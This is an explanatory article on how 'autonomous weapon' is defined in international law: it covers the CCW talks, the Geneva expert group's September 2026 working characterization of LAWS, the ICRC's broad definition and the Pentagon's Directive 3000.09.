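# What "autonomous weapon" means in international law and in debates on AI risk

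## The weapons convention and why the definition matters

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors and programming determine what it strikes and when. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses the term in this broad sense, and so do many states, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Some governments use the term more narrowly, for advanced machines of the future, and many people who write about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have in mind swarms of AI-driven drones or weapons beyond human control. No treaty in force defines the term. Since 2014 governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the name lethal autonomous weapon systems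 (LAWS), and in September 2026 their expert group adopted a working description by consensus.

### The convention and its protocols

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. States adopted it on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force on 2 December 1983. The United Nations Treaty Collection's record, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, lists 128 parties.

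By itself the convention bans no weapon. It is a framework, with general provisions on how states join and how they negotiate additions. The bans and restrictions sit in separate protocols, of which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five:

- Protocol I prohibits weapons designed to injure by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body.
- Amended Protocol II, from 1996, deals with mines, booby traps and similar devices.
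- Protocol III prohibits the use of incendiary weapons against civilians.
- Protocol IV, from 1995, prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently. States agreed on it before anyone had used such a weapon.
- Protocol V, from 2003, deals with the clearance of unexploded and abandoned munitions after a war.

A state that joins the convention must accept at least two of its protocols and may decline the others, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. In July 2023, the convention had 126 parties, of which 119 had joined Protocol I but only 97 had joined Protocol V. Any party may propose a new protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing ones do not cover, but all parties must agree to add it. Rules on autonomous weapons could enter the convention this way.

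That last requirement reflects a general habit. The parties had always proceeded by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote, according to a United Nations document from the convention's Second Review Conference. In practice, this means one country can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch complains in *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) that a few countries used this power at the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, to prevent progress on both incendiary weapons and autonomous weapons. The need for consensus also affects minor business. The United Nations' *Final report* (2023) records that the parties could not even agree to confirm their rules of procedure at their November 2023 meeting.

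There is still a case for the consensus rule. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing to diplomats in New York, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the expert group on autonomous weapons, pointed out that the convention's parties include all the major military powers, unlike those of some other weapons treaties. He thought it better to take extra time and keep everybody on board than to reach a quick result with little support among militarily important states. Under this rule, a definition needs wording that every party will accept, including those that build the weapons.

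### From a four-day meeting to a draft text

Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, raised the subject of autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council in 2013. Six months later, on 15 November, the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following spring, with a mandate to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems".

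Gandenberger (2013), in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, reports that Cuba wanted to delete the mandate's reference to emerging technologies and that Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" next to "emerging", also without success. The wording mattered because armies already owned weapons that could pick their own targets, and "emerging" turned attention away from them. When in den Bosch briefed diplomats twelve years later, delegations were still arguing over whether to include existing defensive systems. They were also arguing over the mandate's word "lethal", which could suggest that the talks exclude weapons that do not kill.

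The first expert meeting, in May 2014, drew record attendance, according to UN Geneva (2014). A second followed in 2015 and a third in April 2016, the latter with a mandate "to discuss further" the same questions (UNODA). In December 2016 the parties replaced these informal meetings with a standing forum, the Group of Governmental Experts (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017), which first met in November 2017. The group is open to all CCW parties and to observer states, international organisations and campaign groups, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's chapter *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, in a yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It adopts its reports by consensus.

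The group's main early product was a list of guiding principles, which began in 2018 as ten "possible" principles. In 2019 the group dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, and the parties adopted the full list that November. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law, the law governing how armed conflict is fought, applies fully to these weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. States should check whether a new weapon would be lawful, assess its risks, and guard it against hacking and acquisition by terrorists. Other principles protect peaceful uses of the technology, warn against describing the machines as if they were people, and name the CCW as an appropriate forum.

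The list does not include a definition. States had generally agreed in 2019 to focus on autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, but they could not agree on which characteristics make a weapon a LAWS. They also disagreed about how to describe the human role. Most states spoke of "human control", while the United States preferred "human judgement" and had "human control" removed from the 2019 report as a stand-alone term, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin.

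The group's 2020 session ended in April 2021 without a substantive report, and later that year its members could not agree on how to reflect their own discussions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task: to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could therefore be a binding protocol or a political declaration. The group had to report to the Seventh Review Conference, which the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) scheduled for November 2026. The chair put his best guess at the elements into a "rolling text" and revised it after each session. This process produced the working description of September 2026, but states remained divided over a binding treaty.

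### The rules that already apply

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, and international humanitarian law does not mention them explicitly, but its rules on attacks apply to any weapon. Three of these rules come up constantly in the debate.

Distinction requires parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape, and the weapon could easily strike those instead.

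Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker can expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, an army lorry parked beside a crowded market is a military objective, but attacking it is unlawful if the explosion would kill dozens of shoppers and the loss of the lorry would barely hinder the enemy.

The rule on precautions in attack requires commanders to do everything feasible to spare civilians. They must verify the target, choose their weapons with civilians in mind, and cancel an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. For example, a commander may be able to choose between an autonomous weapon that strikes too fast for anyone to intervene and another weapon that an operator can call off. If the second is feasible to use and would reduce the danger to civilians, the rule may oblige the commander to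 use it.

All three rules call for judgement about a particular situation, and the law requires people to make that judgement. The way an autonomous weapon works makes this difficult.

### What happens after activation

A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. Some models dive only on a target an operator has chosen. Others can work autonomously, and an attack with one of these on enemy air-defence radars would run roughly as follows.

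1. A person activates the weapon and sends it to an area where radars are likely to be.
2. Its sensors take readings of the surroundings. In this case they pick up radar signals; other weapons measure heat, light, shape, movement, sound or weight.
3. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a stored pattern that stands for a type of target. Here the profile is the signal of a certain kind of military radar.
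4. When the readings fit the profile, the drone dives and explodes. Nobody confirms the target first.

The process need not involve AI. A target profile can be as simple as a certain weight on a pressure plate, which is why some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. But under the ICRC's definition, the ability to steer itself towards a target does not make a missile an autonomous weapon if a person chose the target.

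When users activate the drone, they do not know which radar it will hit, or exactly when or where it will strike. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a description of a target and the area and period in which something may match it, whereas a soldier who fires a guided missile at a tank has chosen that specific tank.

The ICRC treats an attack as beginning when the weapon is activated, although it acknowledges that views differ on this point. On this view, the commander must apply rules that depend on the particular target and its surroundings by judging in advance every strike that could follow, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, and allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. How hard this is depends on the target. An enemy submarine is a military objective by its nature and will still be one tomorrow. A civilian vehicle that carries troops to the front in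 the morning may be an ordinary civilian vehicle again by the afternoon, with the same shape and heat. People are harder still to judge, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it can produce similar sensor readings, yet the law protects only the first. For these reasons the ICRC wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and number of strikes.

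Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that in the 2019 talks Russia and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law, for instance by applying force more precisely. Brazil, Chile and Pakistan were among those who feared the opposite. The precision argument is good where the target profile is reliable. It is much weaker in the case of the civilians fleeing in their trucks, because a weapon can hit exactly what fits its profile and still hit civilians.

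### Scope and prohibition

A definition in a set of rules on weapons can determine which weapons the rules cover or which they forbid. Amended Protocol II of the CCW covers mines, booby traps and other devices, but a device that meets its definition of a mine is not necessarily forbidden. The protocol completely prohibits anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find. It allows mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves only inside areas that are fenced, marked and monitored.

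The ICRC proposes the same structure for autonomous weapons. Its definition is very broad, but the ICRC would ban only two groups: weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to target humans directly. All others would remain lawful within limits. The rolling text that in den Bosch described in 2025 also put the working characterization in one "box" and the prohibitions and regulations in another.

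In public debate, people often confuse defining which weapons the rules cover with deciding which weapons to ban. A close-in weapon system, for example, is a rapid-firing gun that detects missiles flying at a warship and shoots them down. It is an autonomous weapon under the broad definition, so someone who takes "autonomous weapon" to mean "weapon to be banned" will conclude that the definition would deprive ships of their last defence, and will sensibly object. Narrowing the definition to, say, machines that learn or set their own goals would exclude the gun, but it would also exclude a simple drone with a fixed program that attacks anything with the body heat of a person. The drone would then not be subject to any rule that relies on the definition, including rules the objector might have welcomed. If the definition sets only the scope of the rules, it can include the gun, and the gun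 can remain lawful subject to conditions such as a human supervisor who can stop it.

The Russian delegation reasoned similarly at a late-night session of the talks in August 2019. It insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS, arguing that autonomy is not necessarily a problem and that many existing weapons already have it. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin note that other delegations were frustrated. Russia's observation is a sound reason not to ban every weapon with some autonomy, but it is a reason to leave such weapons out of the description of LAWS only if being included already counts against a weapon.

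A government might reply that inclusion does count against a weapon in the long run, because restrictions can lead to bans. The CCW restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, and a year later most states banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. This gives even someone who keeps the two jobs apart a serious reason to care about scope. The precedent is more reassuring for the owners of the ship's gun, because the 1997 ban applied to mines set off by a person's presence or contact and left anti-vehicle mines lawful.

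## The working definition agreed in September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the last day of its three-year mandate. Paragraph 25 contains the working characterization of LAWS. In outline, a LAWS combines weapons with other technology and is able to identify a target, select it and engage it while no human operator intervenes. Subparagraph (a) concerns the choices people make about targets before the weapon acts, (b) concerns attacks that injure people or destroy objects without killing anyone, and (c) leaves room for later changes.

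Delegates were still working on the report on Friday evening, when the chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting overrun without changing its official date. This may be why AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday. Before the adoption, he read out the understandings on which the group had worked. His statement, preserved in an automatic United Nations transcript, helps with several cases that the drafts left unclear.

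### How the wording changed

The group began with a broader description, provisionally agreeing in November 2024 on a system able "to identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a human user's intervention, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). It dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December, as Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator intervenes, so a weapon must now perform all three functions to meet the definition.

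In March 2026 in den Bosch suggested an exception for weapons whose specific targets people have chosen, and the draft of 5 June extended it to groups of targets. The final session opened on 31 August, and delegates spent most of that day on paragraph 25. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, covers the morning's debate. In the afternoon, according to a second United Nations transcript, in den Bosch put a revised paragraph on the screen. Between December and September the main elements changed as follows:

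| Element | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Chair's revision of 31 August 2026 | Chair's statement of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts belong together | "functionally integrated" | "operate together" | No mention |
| Ability or purpose | "can" | "to"; many delegations asked for "can" again | "is capable of" |
| Lethality in the opening sentence | Only in the name LAWS | "with lethal force" | No mention of "lethal force"; capability also governs the manner of engagement |
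| People set target characteristics | Weapon stays in | Weapon stays in | Weapon stays in |
| People choose the actual targets | No exception | Weapon is out if people determine a specific target or "specific group of targets" and "the moment of engagement" | Weapon is out if people have themselves determined the specific group; no mention of timing |
| Attack kills nobody | Weapon stays in | Weapon stays in | Weapon stays in |

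### The parts and the three functions

A weapon system may consist of several machines. A drone might carry the explosive while a radar some kilometres away finds the target and a computer in a vehicle directs the attack. Russia and Mexico wanted the characterization to cover such arrangements and saw the phrase "functionally integrated" as a way to do this. Israel objected that the phrase could also cover outside sources of information that are not part of the weapon. The United States also opposed the phrase and suggested wording to show that the system as a whole, rather than each component, identifies targets. Australia understood that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems (software that helps people choose targets) when they only supply a weapon with information.

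Russia, the United Kingdom and Brazil found In den Bosch's replacement, "operate together", acceptable. Pakistan could accept it on the understanding that the components may sit in separate units. The phrase does not fully resolve Israel's concern. It clearly excludes a satellite photograph that a commander studies before an attack, but it less clearly excludes a distant sensor that sends target positions directly to a munition in flight.

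Replacing "and/or" with a requirement that a weapon identify, select and engage targets narrowed the text, at least on paper. Norway called the change a big concession. For example, if an analyst marks ten vehicles as hostile and a weapon then decides which of them to strike, the weapon selects and engages the targets, but its owner could argue that it is not a LAWS because a person identified them.

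Sari doubts that the three verbs can determine which weapons the characterization covers, because people always contribute to identification. They choose the kind of target, build the target profile and decide how close a match must be, and the machine then does the matching. Sari therefore recommended going back to "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification, so that a token human contribution to one function could not take a weapon outside the characterization. For the ten vehicles, Sari would ask whether a person had already chosen those particular vehicles as targets. The group kept all three verbs but addressed this question separately in subparagraph (a).

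South Africa wanted the definition to say that a LAWS must "positively" identify its target, to add some certainty and make it easier to hold people accountable. Norway agreed with the aim but pointed out that the change would exclude weapons too crude to identify anything reliably, which are more worrying than weapons that can. A reliability requirement is better suited to a rule about LAWS than to the definition.

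### Capability or design

India and Israel wanted to replace "can" with "designed to". Israel argued that weapons law commonly defines weapons by their design because design reflects intended use, and that the CCW's protocols contain such language. India stressed that it did not mean "primarily designed to", a phrase in the protocol on incendiary weapons that had led to disputes.

China proposed a test of primary purpose, which would cover only systems designed primarily to cause death to persons. It gave the example of a device that marks or illuminates targets on a battlefield. Such a device might hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances, and China feared that it would then count as a LAWS under a test of capability.

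In den Bosch replied with the example of the 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot down aircraft but also proved formidable against tanks. Armies often find new uses for weapons, and he thought that intentions were not always clear. Norway added that few weapons are designed specifically to kill people. Most are built to produce a physical effect, such as an explosion, which soldiers can use in various ways. A test like China's could exclude a drone built to destroy vehicles, even if it regularly killed the people inside them.

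The 31 August revision by In den Bosch described weapons and components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target. India welcomed this wording as a bridge between the two camps. Ireland disliked it for the same reason, since "to" could suggest purpose. Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Pakistan asked to restore "can".

The supporters of a capability test won. In his statement of 4 September, in den Bosch recorded that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, and that the group had considered but not adopted tests of purpose or primary function. A capability test has a practical advantage because outsiders can examine what a weapon does more easily than what its designers intended. China's concern that the definition is too broad is still partly justified, because a weapon may have an autonomous mode that its owner never intends to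 use, and on a plain reading it still has the capability.

### The dispute over "lethal"

Russia, the United States, South Korea, India and Israel wanted the characterization to give more weight to the word "lethal" in the mandate. Russia proposed the words "causing death to a person" because it thought a text covering weapons that only damage infrastructure would go beyond the mandate. South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" after "engage a target", and argued that this would preserve the existing compromise because subparagraph (b) would not change. Under (b), a weapon remains a LAWS even if its use only injures people or damages objects.

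Panama replied that the term "lethal" has no legal basis in international humanitarian law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death. It asked whether the text would exclude a weapon that took off a civilian's limb without killing them. Austria, Cuba, Brazil and others also objected, mostly because the new phrase was undefined and seemed to contradict (b). Norway argued that if a weapon has to cause death to be a LAWS, as in Russia's version, nobody can tell whether it is one until someone has fired it.

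South Korea's version avoids this difficulty if "lethal" describes what a weapon can do. A drone with an explosive warhead can kill, so it would count even if it destroyed only an empty radar station. Pakistan was willing to consider the phrase if it was read this way. In den Bosch included "with lethal force" in his revision and told Panama bluntly that he needed it to get consensus. When Austria said the phrase was uncertain, he borrowed a meaning from criminal law that would cover the lost limb: force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily injury.

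Read this way, the phrase would have changed little for bombs, missiles and guns. It would have mattered more for weapons that disable equipment without much danger to people, such as a device that jams a drone's radio link. Brazil suggested "physical force", which would exclude many such devices without any debate about lethality, and Switzerland suggested "with force". The United States was open to dropping "lethal" in this way. By the end of that day, in den Bosch saw two choices, "with lethal force" or "with force".

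His statement on 4 September used neither phrase, but he recorded that "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement, which suggests that some reference to force remained. He added that any system with the relevant capability falls within the characterization when someone uses it. On either wording, therefore, the test is what the weapon can do, whether or not a particular attack kills anyone.

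### Describing a target and choosing one

Subparagraph (a) begins by providing that a weapon can still be a LAWS when a human being has determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", in the wording of the 2026 drafts. For example, a person who loads the heat signature of a tank into a munition has determined such characteristics. The rule is there because somebody always tells an autonomous weapon what to look for, and if that were enough to exclude a weapon, the characterization would cover almost none.

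The exception came later. Under the June draft, a system was not a LAWS if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets". Brazil understood the exception as a way to exclude fire-and-forget weapons, such as missiles that need no guidance from the operator after launch. Turkey insisted on keeping it. Norway considered it unnecessary because it saw no harm in including uncontroversial weapons in a description, but accepted it as part of the compromise.

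The word "group" was a problem because, as Pakistan pointed out, armed forces in practice determine groups by their characteristics. If "every tank in this district" counts as a group of targets that a commander has determined, the exception cancels the rule. LAWS would then not include the weapons that had caused most concern, which are those released over a wide area to look for anything that matches a profile.

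In den Bosch tried to fix this in August by inserting "specific" before "group". The ICRC, Switzerland, Austria, Norway and several others wanted the word one place further on, so that the text read "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that a specific group might still let the weapon pick individual targets within it, whereas in a group of specific targets a person would already have chosen each one. Russia rejected the change for this reason, because it wanted a group as such to be able to count as the target without anyone having to identify each element. In den Bosch also refused, arguing that if every member had to be specific, the words "group of" would add nothing. Pakistan and Mexico accepted the same point but proposed deleting those words, leaving "the specific target or targets".

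In den Bosch kept his word order, but his statement of 4 September largely accommodated the critics. He said that a "specific group of targets" is a grouping that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people determine only a category or class, and the system decides which objects within it to identify, select and engage, the system remains a LAWS. He invited comments, and no delegation disputed this reading at that meeting.

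### Two attacks on tanks

An operator watches a road through a drone's camera, sees a tank, confirms that it belongs to the enemy and fires a missile at it. The missile recognises the tank's shape and follows it without further help. The missile is not a LAWS in this attack, because a person determined the specific target. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement from the Geneva talks, the United States described a similar attack and classed the weapon as semi-autonomous under its own military's definitions.

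Suppose a commander sends a munition over an area ten kilometres wide with instructions to attack any tank it finds in the next two hours. The munition is a LAWS because the commander has specified a class of target but has not determined which tank it will strike. The commander may not know whether there are any tanks in the area. Limiting the search to that area does not make the tanks inside it a formation that someone has identified.

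Sari draws the line here because the legal duty to verify targets applies to the particular thing under attack. A commander can decide in advance that rocket launchers are military objectives, but that does not establish that the object a sensor has just detected is a rocket launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. A person who picks the target can check this before launch, but if the munition picks it, the check can only happen after launch and the machine has to do at least part of it.

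The line is less clear for an attack on a column of tanks. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) gives the example of an American missile designed to carry six smaller munitions up to 190 miles and release them over a concentration of enemy armour. Operators select the group, and each small munition then finds its own vehicle. As in den Bosch reads the characterization, this attack falls outside it if the operators have identified a particular column, even though no person has decided which vehicle each munition will hit. The ICRC's word order would probably put the attack inside.

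The United States also said that the missile fired at one tank and the munition sent to search for tanks may be the same weapon, used in different ways. This is hard to reconcile with a characterization based on capability. The opening sentence of paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do, but the exception depends on what people have done in a particular attack. One sensible reading is that a missile with a search mode has the capability of a LAWS from the time it is built, and that the exception applies only to attacks in which people have determined the target. On that reading, a state that has to review such a missile before its first use would need to treat it as a LAWS.

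### When the choice goes out of date

Brazil accepted that the characterization should exclude a fire-and-forget missile, since it flies for a short time and the operator has a fair idea of what it will find. But a loitering munition can also be directed at a specific target, and it might search for hours or days. An operator could choose a particular military truck in the morning, when it stands alone in a field, and the munition could reach it in the evening outside a hospital. The exception would still apply because a person chose the target, but that person's assessment of the attack would no longer be reliable. Ireland made the same objection about distance as well as time, since the original judgement becomes less reliable the longer and further a system operates.

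Brazil therefore proposed that the exception should apply only if people also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". The revision by In den Bosch used a shorter condition, "the moment of engagement". Pakistan called this condition the most important improvement in the text, provided that people had to determine both the target and the moment.

Several other delegations thought the condition unworkable. Singapore said that nobody can specify in advance the exact moment when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target. India feared that the condition would turn cruise missiles into LAWS. Nigeria opposed it because it believed the condition would widen the exception. Turkey, also opposed, correctly argued that an extra condition makes an exception harder to meet, so more weapons would count as LAWS, including some ordinary fire-and-forget weapons.

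The United Kingdom proposed "circumstances of engagement" instead, and Brazil, France and Ukraine preferred this. It comes closer to the real concern, because the truck's new position beside a hospital matters much more than the exact minute of the strike. South Korea doubted whether anyone could determine circumstances precisely on a battlefield and suggested "anticipated or general" circumstances. The United States preferred "the timing of the attack", which would require planners to think about time without fixing a precise moment. Bangladesh's warning applies to any condition about time, since a commander might satisfy it by setting a very long period and leaving the weapon to decide when to strike within it.

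India and Singapore suggested dealing with duration elsewhere in the report, among the measures for using LAWS. This is reasonable for weapons that the characterization covers, but Brazil's loitering munition falls under the exception, so it is not a LAWS and those measures do not apply to it. For this reason, Norway would have preferred to include such weapons and regulate them according to how long and how widely they operate. France answered, correctly, that international humanitarian law still governs weapons outside the characterization. The commander who sent the munition after the truck would still have to take precautions, but would have no specific limit on how long the munition may search.

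In den Bosch did not mention time or circumstances when he explained the exception on 4 September. His explanation was about who determined the group of targets, so it does not answer the objection that the decision may be many hours old.

### Later changes and legal weight

Subparagraph (c) lets states revise the characterization later. The December draft allowed them to modify it and exclude certain types of system, and by the final session the draft also allowed them to include further types. This helped governments with opposite worries accept the same paragraph. Czechia did not want the text to capture air and missile defences automatically, and (c) lets states reconsider such systems later. Cameroon valued the clause because technology may change what autonomy means in practice. Norway also took some comfort from it, but warned that it is easier to narrow a broad description later than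 to broaden a narrow one.

Paragraph 25 does not bind any state. Portugal and France pointed out that the revised draft report was not a treaty when in den Bosch circulated it on 3 September, according to a third United Nations transcript. The group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference consider and endorse the whole set of elements, without prejudice to later discussions. Endorsement would give the characterization more political authority, but states would still have to put it into a protocol and join that protocol to make it binding.

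Turkey went further and put reservations on record shortly before the adoption. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not prejudge the nature of any future instrument. It reads "must" in the text as referring only to duties that each state already has. This matters to Turkey because it has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks. Turkey also does not accept that the text reflects settled customary law, which would bind states whatever treaties they had joined. It regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and open to later change, and stated that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument.

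Austria wants that step. At a preparatory meeting the following week, covered in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, it called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol based on the agreed elements. It also complained that the outcome was well below its expectations, because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had disappeared. In den Bosch had removed one of these, on manufacturing and related matters, on 3 September. In the December draft, it said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties, so he left the matter for possible negotiations.

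Russia welcomed the report at the same meeting and hoped that the Review Conference would endorse it. It added that its position on regulation had not changed and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions.

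## The broad view: any weapon that selects its own target

The Geneva characterization depends mostly on what a weapon can do, with exceptions that states negotiated. Supporters of the broad view would define autonomous weapons by function alone, so any weapon that selects its own target would count, however simple or sophisticated it is.

### The Red Cross definition

The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, proposes a treaty definition that covers any weapon system "designed to select and engage one or more targets" that needs no human intervention after activation. The ICRC suggests adding that sensor readings trigger the use of force on the basis of a "generalized" target profile.

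A target profile is "generalized" if it fits any target of a type, such as any lorry of a given shape. But if an operator points out one lorry and a missile stores its image, the missile is following a target that a person picked.

The submission also counts human actions as intervention only if they materially affect how the weapon selects or engages targets. A weapon would still meet the definition if its operator had to press a key every minute to keep it running but learned nothing about its targets.

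India and Israel wanted the expert group in Geneva to use the wording "designed to", but the group did not adopt it. The 2026 version of the ICRC's position paper uses "can", which suits the broad view better because the people who use a weapon face the same difficulty whether or not its designers meant it to select its own targets.

The technology may be rudimentary or complex and need not include AI. The ICRC counts mines, some loitering munitions and the guns that protect ships from missiles. Even a cheap munition with a heat sensor and a few lines of code would qualify if the sensor's readings determined what it hit. But the definition covers only weapons that select their own targets. An aircraft that could fly itself a thousand kilometres and navigate without satellite signals would fall outside it if a person chose the target of each bomb.

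### Why the machinery makes no difference

The ICRC starts from the legal requirement that users be able to direct a weapon at a specific military objective, and to anticipate and limit its effects. It accepts that this does not always require direct control over the weapon, so the law does not prohibit every autonomous weapon. But the law does require users to control the effects of each attack, which is difficult when they do not know what the weapon will strike.

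Suppose two munitions search the same road for tanks. One has a fixed program that compares radar echoes with a stored pattern, and the other has a neural network trained on thousands of photographs. With either munition, the commander does not know at launch which vehicle it will hit, or when. Better recognition would make a munition less likely to mistake a tractor for a tank, but the commander still would not know whether a real tank would be beside a clinic when the munition found it.

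A more advanced machine might detect the clinic and not fire. The ICRC answers that the law leaves this judgement to people. Someone who thinks a good enough machine could make the judgement will see an important difference between the two munitions, and so will be less willing to put them in one category.

The ICRC's own technical paper, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), also shows a difference between the two munitions. It distinguishes between predicting the outcome of using a system and knowing the process by which it works. The outcome of using an autonomous system is always somewhat unpredictable, because the environment triggers the system. Machine learning can make the process unpredictable as well. An engineer can work out which radar echoes will set off the fixed program, but may be unable to explain why the neural network attacked a combine harvester.

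So the user's ignorance about the target is the same problem whatever the machinery, but AI can add a second one. This is a good reason for extra rules on AI weapons, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable ones. The ICRC also considers weapons that keep learning after activation likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would already make them unlawful. But these concerns about AI are not a reason to exclude the fixed-program munition from the definition.

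Requiring AI in the definition would also create a loophole, because a manufacturer could take a weapon outside the rules by replacing its software with something cruder, without making anyone safer. The ICRC adds that a definition based on the human role will stay relevant as the technology changes.

### The campaign groups' version

Campaigners for a treaty often describe the same process as sensor-based targeting, in which a sensor reading, rather than a person's choice of a particular target, triggers the use of force. This phrase avoids the word "select", which can suggest a machine weighing up its options. A device that fires when a heat reading passes a threshold does not select anything in the everyday sense, but it clearly targets by sensor. The campaigners' description is very close in substance to the ICRC's definition, which also relies on sensors and profiles.

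Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, welcomed the ICRC's position in 2021, including its broad terms and its combination of prohibitions with other regulations. The group thought the debate had suffered for years from unstable terms and from people talking past each other. It hoped a common structure would show governments and campaigners that they agreed on more than they realised.

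### The Pentagon's three categories

The United States military has a similar definition. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once someone has activated them. It covers non-lethal force, so it avoids the Geneva dispute over the word "lethal". It does not apply to mines or cyber weapons.

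The definition does not mention AI. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes a US defence official who expected AI's role to grow but said not all autonomous weapon systems would use it.

The directive distinguishes these categories:

- An **autonomous weapon system** can choose and attack its own targets after activation.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** can do so too, but an operator is able to step in and stop it before it causes unacceptable damage.
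- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still track targets, decide when to fire and steer itself to the point of impact.

Supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, because they select their own targets even though a person can stop them. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles while an officer watches, ready to stop it, is autonomous. The same gun is working semi-autonomously if it waits for the officer to pick each missile.

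The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. In den Bosch made almost the same distinction in September 2026, so on this point the Geneva text is very close to American policy.

The line is harder to apply in combat. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether drones that hunt for them one by one still count as semi-autonomous.

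The semi-autonomous category also departs from a purely functional test, because it depends on what the military intends. As Just Security notes, armed forces can field a weapon capable of full autonomy as a semi-autonomous one through doctrine and policy alone. Such limits restrain the weapon's use while they last, but a commander under pressure could lift them without the engineering work needed to add full autonomy to a weapon that lacked it.

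### The order to update the directive

The Pentagon issued the first version of the directive in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), most recently updated it in January 2023. The core definition hardly changed. The 2012 version referred to intervention "by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 definition omits "human", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

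On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a deadline of 90 days, with yearly reviews afterwards. That deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 definitions remain the latest public ones.

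The 2023 text of the directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further input from an operator. Public descriptions of the directive can mislead on this point. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

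CSIS calls the American definition "functional, not physical" and wants the update to take this further by covering any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands munitions from elsewhere. This is consistent with the broad view. If a program assigns targets to a hundred drones and launches them without human approval, examining only the drones would leave out the software that selects the targets.

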